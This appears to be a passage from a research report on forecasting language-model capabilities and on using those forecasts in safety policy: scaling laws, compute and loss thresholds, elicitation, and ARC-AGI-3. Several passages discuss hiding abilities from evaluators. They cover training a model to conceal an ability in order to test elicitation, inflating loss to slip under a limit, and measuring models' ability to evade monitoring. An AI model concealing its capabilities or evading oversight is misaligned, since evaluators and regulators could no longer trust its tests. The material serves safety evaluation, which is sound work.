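An error of 1 nat is ten times the tolerance and makes the forecast useless. On CommonsenseQA, removing a single checkpoint caused an error that large, and so did an unlucky sample of the tuning data. On GSM8K, the forecast narrowly failed without the last three checkpoints but succeeded without the last four, so the limit of 3.9 times partly reflects luck. The estimated margins of error did not always indicate that a forecast was unreliable. With the unlucky sample on CommonsenseQA, the 90 percent interval covered errors from 1.6 to 2.6 nats, which excluded the true onset.

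Forecasters cannot measure these errors in advance, but they can refit the formula without the last checkpoint and check whether the forecast changes. On CommonsenseQA, this check would have exposed the problem before anyone trained a larger model.

Snell and colleagues also tried two practical uses. In one, they correctly predicted that a second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different data, would show ability on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. They measured both losses on the same outside text so that the two series could be compared. Such predictions could help developers choose between training datasets without training large models on each.

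The other was a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 percent on the first attempt. The formula predicted an onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody has been able to check the forecast.

It is still unclear why fine-tuning moves the onset. On MMLU, LoRA worked about as well as full fine-tuning, even in its smallest form, which changes the parameters only in a very limited way. The onset barely moved with five examples in the prompt instead of none, or with a form of prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Changing the parameters therefore seems to matter, although prompts with hundreds of examples might also have worked. Snell and colleagues leave open whether tuning uncovers an ability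 the model already has or speeds up the ability's development. The forecast does not require an answer, as long as the shift follows the formula.

The method needs training examples for the task, and may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may not work for models trained by distillation, which now include many of the best small models. They did not test whether a similar formula could predict when instruction tuning will begin to help on held-out tasks. A developer would need that prediction to forecast a threshold like FLAN's.

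### Fitting many public models at once

Training a series of models of increasing size is expensive, and most public families contain only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 existing base models from 21 families. Because these models were trained on different data, the same amount of compute produced very different abilities. Ruan and colleagues assumed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general capabilities, and that the same capabilities determine benchmark scores in every family.

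To measure the capabilities, they collected each model's results on eight standard benchmarks and looked for combinations that explained most of the variation between models. Three combinations explained about 97 percent. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80 percent by itself. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

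If S is the list of a model's three capability scores and C is its training compute, the two parts of the law are

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot S + c)}}$$

Each model family f has its own θ and ν. The weights w and the constant c depend on the task but are the same for all families, so they can be estimated using data from every model. Within families, the first capability score rose almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9.

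The researchers fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on the 30 trained with more. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Accuracy followed a smooth S-curve on each, and the fitted curves predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than training compute did.

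For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value because too many of the smaller models were already almost perfect. The reduced limit is about 2.1 × 10²² operations, close to the 2.3 × 10²² at which, according to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 begins to do three-digit arithmetic.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas and, four months later, tested them on 20 models released in the meantime, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate. This is a stronger test than holding out existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the method to suit the results.

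However, the researchers predicted a large model's score on one task from its scores on other benchmarks, which they could obtain only after the model was trained. They compared this with predicting from training compute, which is known beforehand. Part of the advantage therefore comes from having more information about the model. To forecast an untrained model's abilities, a developer must first extrapolate the relationship between compute and capability for that model family, which has the same problems as the two-step method.

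Some of the smaller models also scored above chance. Ruan and colleagues write that they could often locate the rise using models that were only slightly above chance. Among dozens of models, a few are likely to be on the lower part of the curve, even when each family on its own seems to jump from failure to success. This is good evidence that sparse data can make an ability look sudden, but it does not show that the method can forecast an ability that no existing model has.

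The same approach works for some techniques applied after pretraining. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with prompts that showed worked reasoning. The gap between the curves predicted with reasonable accuracy how much the reasoning prompts would help stronger models. Someone could forecast the gain from instruction tuning by fitting one curve to base models and another to their tuned versions, but the team left fine-tuning to future work. They did include instruction-tuned models in a test of AI agents, where weaker models' results predicted those of GPT-4. That test held out only one or two models on each benchmark, too few to show how reliable the forecasts are.

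Contamination is another risk for this method. If a model has trained on the questions in a standard benchmark, its capability score will be too high, and so will the forecast for a new task. The researchers acknowledge that their law does not account for this.

### How often the trends hold

A successful forecast on a few tests may owe something to the choice of tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to find out how many follow a simple trend. That study had used the formula

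$$y = a\,e^{c x} + b$$

where x is the loss on a validation text and y is the task score. If the formula holds, the points form a straight line when the score is plotted against e^(cx), and a forecaster can extend the line.

The researchers sorted the 46 tasks by the shape of their curves, and one type of formula fitted only 18 of them (39 percent) well. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy or showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply. Some of the tasks with a steep climb might still be predictable with an S-curve or with fine-tuning. All the data came from a single study.

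Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend. The researchers compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, and three showed clearly different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave the models more answer choices. On BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range. A developer should therefore confirm a trend with the exact prompts, scoring and data planned for the large model.

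Researchers also disagree about whether to predict a model's loss before predicting its task score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted formulas to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested them on models trained with more. Formulas that predicted the score directly from compute did better than those that predicted the loss first. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training text. The two teams used different formulas and models, so their results don't prove that either approach is better in general.

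Fitting accuracy directly to compute probably requires models that already score above chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a 2026 result in which a formula with just two fitted values could predict accuracy from compute, but only under that condition.

Researchers often cannot find out why two results disagree. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 28 described how they had fitted their curves, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints. For most of the papers, outsiders could not repeat the fit or try a different formula on the same data.

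*Small-Scale Experiments* is more optimistic, but about a narrower use. With careful tuning, the researchers accurately forecast the loss of a 268-million-parameter model from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They recommend such experiments for choosing between model designs trained on the same data, the only case in which they trust loss as a guide to ability. A developer can make that choice without knowing what abilities the model will have. Comparing different training data would require forecasts of task scores, which the researchers consider too unreliable.

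### Testing a forecast before relying on it

A formula's close fit to the small models is weak evidence that it will predict the large one well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the two-step formulas often fitted the training data better than the direct ones but predicted the larger models worse. A formula with more adjustable values can fit the noise in the small models' scores, and extrapolation magnifies the resulting error.

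The only convincing test of the formula is whether it can predict the scores of the largest models when fitted only to smaller ones. Leaving out models at random mostly tests whether it can predict scores between sizes it has already been fitted to. A developer with models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters could fit the formula to those up to 300 million, predict the score at 3 billion, and then do the same using models up to 1 billion. If the error grows quickly with the gap between the largest fitted model and the predicted one, there is little reason to trust a forecast for 30 billion parameters.

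The forecaster should choose the formula, prompts and tasks before looking at the held-out results, and report every task, including any that turn out to be noisy. It also helps to compare the error with that of a naive forecast, such as predicting that the large model will score the same as the best small one. On a test where scores barely change, a forecast that is off by 2 points may be no better than the naive one.

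Finally, the large model needs more than one training run if the ability varies between seeds. If half the runs succeed and half fail, a forecast of the average score could be accurate and still be wrong about every individual model. None of the methods here predicts such a split, and the warning signs Howe found for individual seeds appear only after training has begun.

When smaller models still perform at chance, the fine-tuning method has the best evidence of the methods compared below, but it has worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute. Snell and colleagues contrast this with the 1,000-fold range that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, on problems that smaller models had already begun to solve.

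| Method | Data needed | Range tested | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps through the loss on correct answers (Bhagia and colleagues) | A ladder of small models with the same data as the large one | 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model | Errors of up to 17.5% on science questions; no useful forecast when small models are at the floor |
| Score predicted directly from compute (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*) | Models above chance | From 6 × 10²¹ operations upward | Errors above 30 points in Bhagia and colleagues' version |
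| Fine-tuning to find the onset (Snell and colleagues) | Checkpoints of a small model and training examples for the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Forecasts that change greatly when one checkpoint or tuning sample changes; untested on distilled models |
| Many public models at once (Ruan and colleagues) | Benchmark scores for dozens of models, or for a well-chosen 10 to 20 | From the compute of a 7-billion Llama 2 up to a 405-billion Llama 3.1 | Needs the large model's own benchmark scores; vulnerable to contamination |
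| Loss formula for comparing designs (*Small-Scale Experiments*) | Hundreds of runs of very small models | From 34 million to 268 million parameters | Unreliable floor at long range; does not forecast task scores or compare training data |

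## Using capability forecasts in safety decisions

Before training a model, a developer has to judge whether it could acquire a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and then judge before release whether it did. Regulators need the same information to decide which models to inspect.

When smaller models all score at chance on a task, fine-tuning them has predicted when the ability will emerge only up to about four times their compute. A developer planning a run with ten times the compute of the last one therefore has no tested way to rule out the ability beforehand. They could pause about a third of the way through the run to test the model, which would split the tenfold increase into two steps of roughly threefold. This still assumes the method works as well for dangerous abilities as it did for exam questions and math problems.

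### What a failed test shows

Let p be the probability, before any test, that a model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the test reveals the ability if it is there. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failed test

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failed test}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

For a model that seemed to have a 20 percent chance of having the ability, this gives:

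| Chance that the test reveals the ability | Probability of the ability after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the benefit of releasing the model now, the developer should hold the model back whenever the probability of that harm is above 1 percent. Only the test in the bottom row can bring the probability down to that level. Repeating a weaker test helps little if the model failed because of a badly chosen prompt, since it will fail again for the same reason.

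Evaluators rarely know s. They can estimate it by training a copy of the model to hide an ability it certainly has, then checking whether the test procedure reveals it.

### Elicitation in safety tests

The history of instruction tuning shows that a failed test can be misleading. If following unfamiliar instructions had been a dangerous ability, a regulator who relied on the 2021 FLAN results would have cleared every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because tuning made all of those models worse. By the end of 2022, BLOOMZ had improved with tuning at 560 million parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, tuning that model took about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 4 percent of what its pretraining had used, so anyone with the model's parameters and a small fraction of the original compute could have done it.

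A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what a determined user could get it to do, and it matters little whether tuning added the ability or gave access to it. The evaluators should therefore have at least as much money, time and skill as that user. They should try several answer formats, put good examples in the prompt, and fine-tune the model if users will be able to. They should also allow many attempts wherever an attacker could recognize a success. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300.

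A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so evaluators need a version that does not refuse. Outside evaluators may not get one. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about Anthropic's model of that name, infers that the UK's AI Safety Institute had only shallow access to it. An evaluator with shallow access could miss abilities that users later bring out, since users have more time and can apply techniques invented after the evaluation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

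Future elicitation methods matter most when a developer publishes a model's parameters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if someone finds a better method, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Compute thresholds in the law

Thorough elicitation is expensive, so lawmakers have looked for a simple measure of which models need it. The two best-known laws use training compute:

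| | EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOPs | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Compute that counts | Pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar steps before deployment | The original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer |
| Legal effect | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings duties to test it, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties to publish information about the model and report critical incidents; further duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
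| Route to change | The European Commission can amend the threshold and can designate models below it | A state agency recommends updates to the definitions every year from 2027 |

Compute thresholds have practical advantages. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run, so the duty to notify the EU can begin before training ends. Unlike parameter count, compute also reflects the length of training.

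No experiment has shown that dangerous abilities begin at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations or California's threshold of 10²⁶. Every ability on the 2022 list of emergent abilities appeared at or below 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the EU threshold. Models with similar compute can also have very different abilities. For example, PaLM succeeded on tasks that LaMDA failed, even though LaMDA used more compute. Small models are far below both thresholds. A model with 10 billion parameters would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, fifteen times as many as SmolLM2, and about 1,670 trillion to reach California's.

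Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that governments relied largely on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining leads to more advanced abilities. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Neither law counts the computation a model uses each time it answers a user. Caputo also cited evidence that progress in pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's 2026 results, described below, have made that part of the argument outdated, but the objection to compute thresholds does not depend on it.

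Anthropic's figures make the objection more pressing. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, most of that year's Claude models fall below California's threshold. Anthropic could still have duties under SB 53, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be covered, and McCandlish's statement does not rule out that the most capable Claude models used more.

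### When an ability moves to a smaller model

A legal threshold set at the model size where an ability first appears will gradually become less effective, because developers can reproduce the ability in a smaller model by training for longer, choosing better data or having a larger model write the training examples.

Counting the compute for synthetic data barely changes this. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generated its million conversations for SmolLM2 at an average of 1,000 tokens each. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the conversations would have taken about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1 percent of SmolLM2's own training. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the larger model. The EU law's explanatory text includes synthetic data generation in a model's compute, but it does not mention training the model that generates the data.

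Some proposals for international agreements depend on compute even more heavily than these laws. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would make advances in training algorithms public on the grounds that inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute than expected, developers could build them sooner on unmonitored clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that a leading model might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that better methods had since cut the requirement to a third of that. The same abilities would then need 10²⁶ FLOPs, which is California's threshold.

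Some abilities will be harder to get into small models than others. A small model can store only so many facts, as the experiment with invented biographies showed, so abilities that depend on a lot of rare knowledge may stay limited to large models for longer, unless the small model can look the facts up. Other abilities may need a minimum number of layers, as counting did.

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a large model should treat it as a warning that smaller models may be capable of it too. Smaller models that passed earlier tests need to be retested with training examples from the large model, because the earlier elicitation may have lacked such examples. The developer also has some time to prepare defenses before others reproduce the ability, provided the large model's parameters and outputs don't leak.

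### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pretraining loss tracks ability more closely than compute does, because it falls when developers improve their algorithms as well as when they use more hardware. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on safety limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior to a specified standard. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

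Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. These losses aren't comparable with the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, because the text and tokenizers differ.

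In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. A regulator who had planned around the trend up to 2025 would have been badly unprepared.

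Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a developer would not know which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is detached from evaluations a developer could act on. The two-step forecasts described earlier can connect loss to performance on some tests, but only if models with higher losses already show progress on those tests.

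### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 work on scaling laws, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objected to using it as a limit.

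The main one is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

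A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Loss also fails to distinguish Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore reason for concern, but a high loss offers little reassurance.

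Kaplan also argues that a company could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite. A subtler change could be enough. If one token in a hundred is an unimportant kind of line break, and the developer makes the model give it a thousandth of its proper probability, the average loss rises by ln(1,000)/100, or about 0.07. That is most of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

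Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of unintended behavior. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

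The strength of Kaplan's main objection depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a model whose pretraining stays the same. A loss limit would eventually hold back progress if reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but progress could continue under the limit if it keeps adding abilities.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted models' capability scores to their release dates and their base models' loss. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. By this estimate, a loss limit would cut the speed of progress by half at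 most.

The result was the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text, which partly answers the concern that newer models look better on OpenAI's measure only because they train on more code. But these developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up. It might also slow down once they had made all the improvements they could to their existing base models. Ivanov does not assume the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

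Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a loss limit, provided a third party enforces it, because a partial slowdown is better than none and companies could improve the rule over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so that abilities could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it.

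Kaplan would instead track a capability score for the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with independent auditors inside the companies. These measurements capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but they come after training and are only as good as the elicitation behind them. Loss is available earlier, so it is sensible to use it to decide when testing must begin and to base the release decision on the tests.

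### A rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3

A reassuring score can quickly go out of date, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the test launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports that ARC Prize verified the perfect score.

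The rise on ARC-AGI-3 between March and November is not evidence of emergence with size, though it looks like an emergent ability on a graph with one point for each month. A graph by date doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of everything else that changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration in benchmark scores to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. So both pretraining and later training may have contributed to the rise.

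The last 30 points came from the setup alone, since the model was the same. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would have reported that Astra failed almost a third of the test. If the ability being tested were dangerous, that error could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

Decisions about safeguards also rely on expert judgment, particularly where no formula applies. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on general forecasting questions) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

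Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Models reached 94 percent by September.

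Revenue is a poor guide to dangerous abilities, but the FrontierMath forecast is close to what a safety team would want to know. A team that relied on that forecast to have safeguards ready when models scored 50 percent would have planned for 2027 at the earliest, and its safeguards would have come too late.

All the forecasts covered the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made most of them wrong together. The next surprise could be a slowdown, so it would be a mistake to correct for these errors by adding a fixed amount to every future forecast. A developer can rely less on forecast dates by deciding in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard, and by setting the trigger low enough to leave time to act. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows that testing every eight months is too infrequent.
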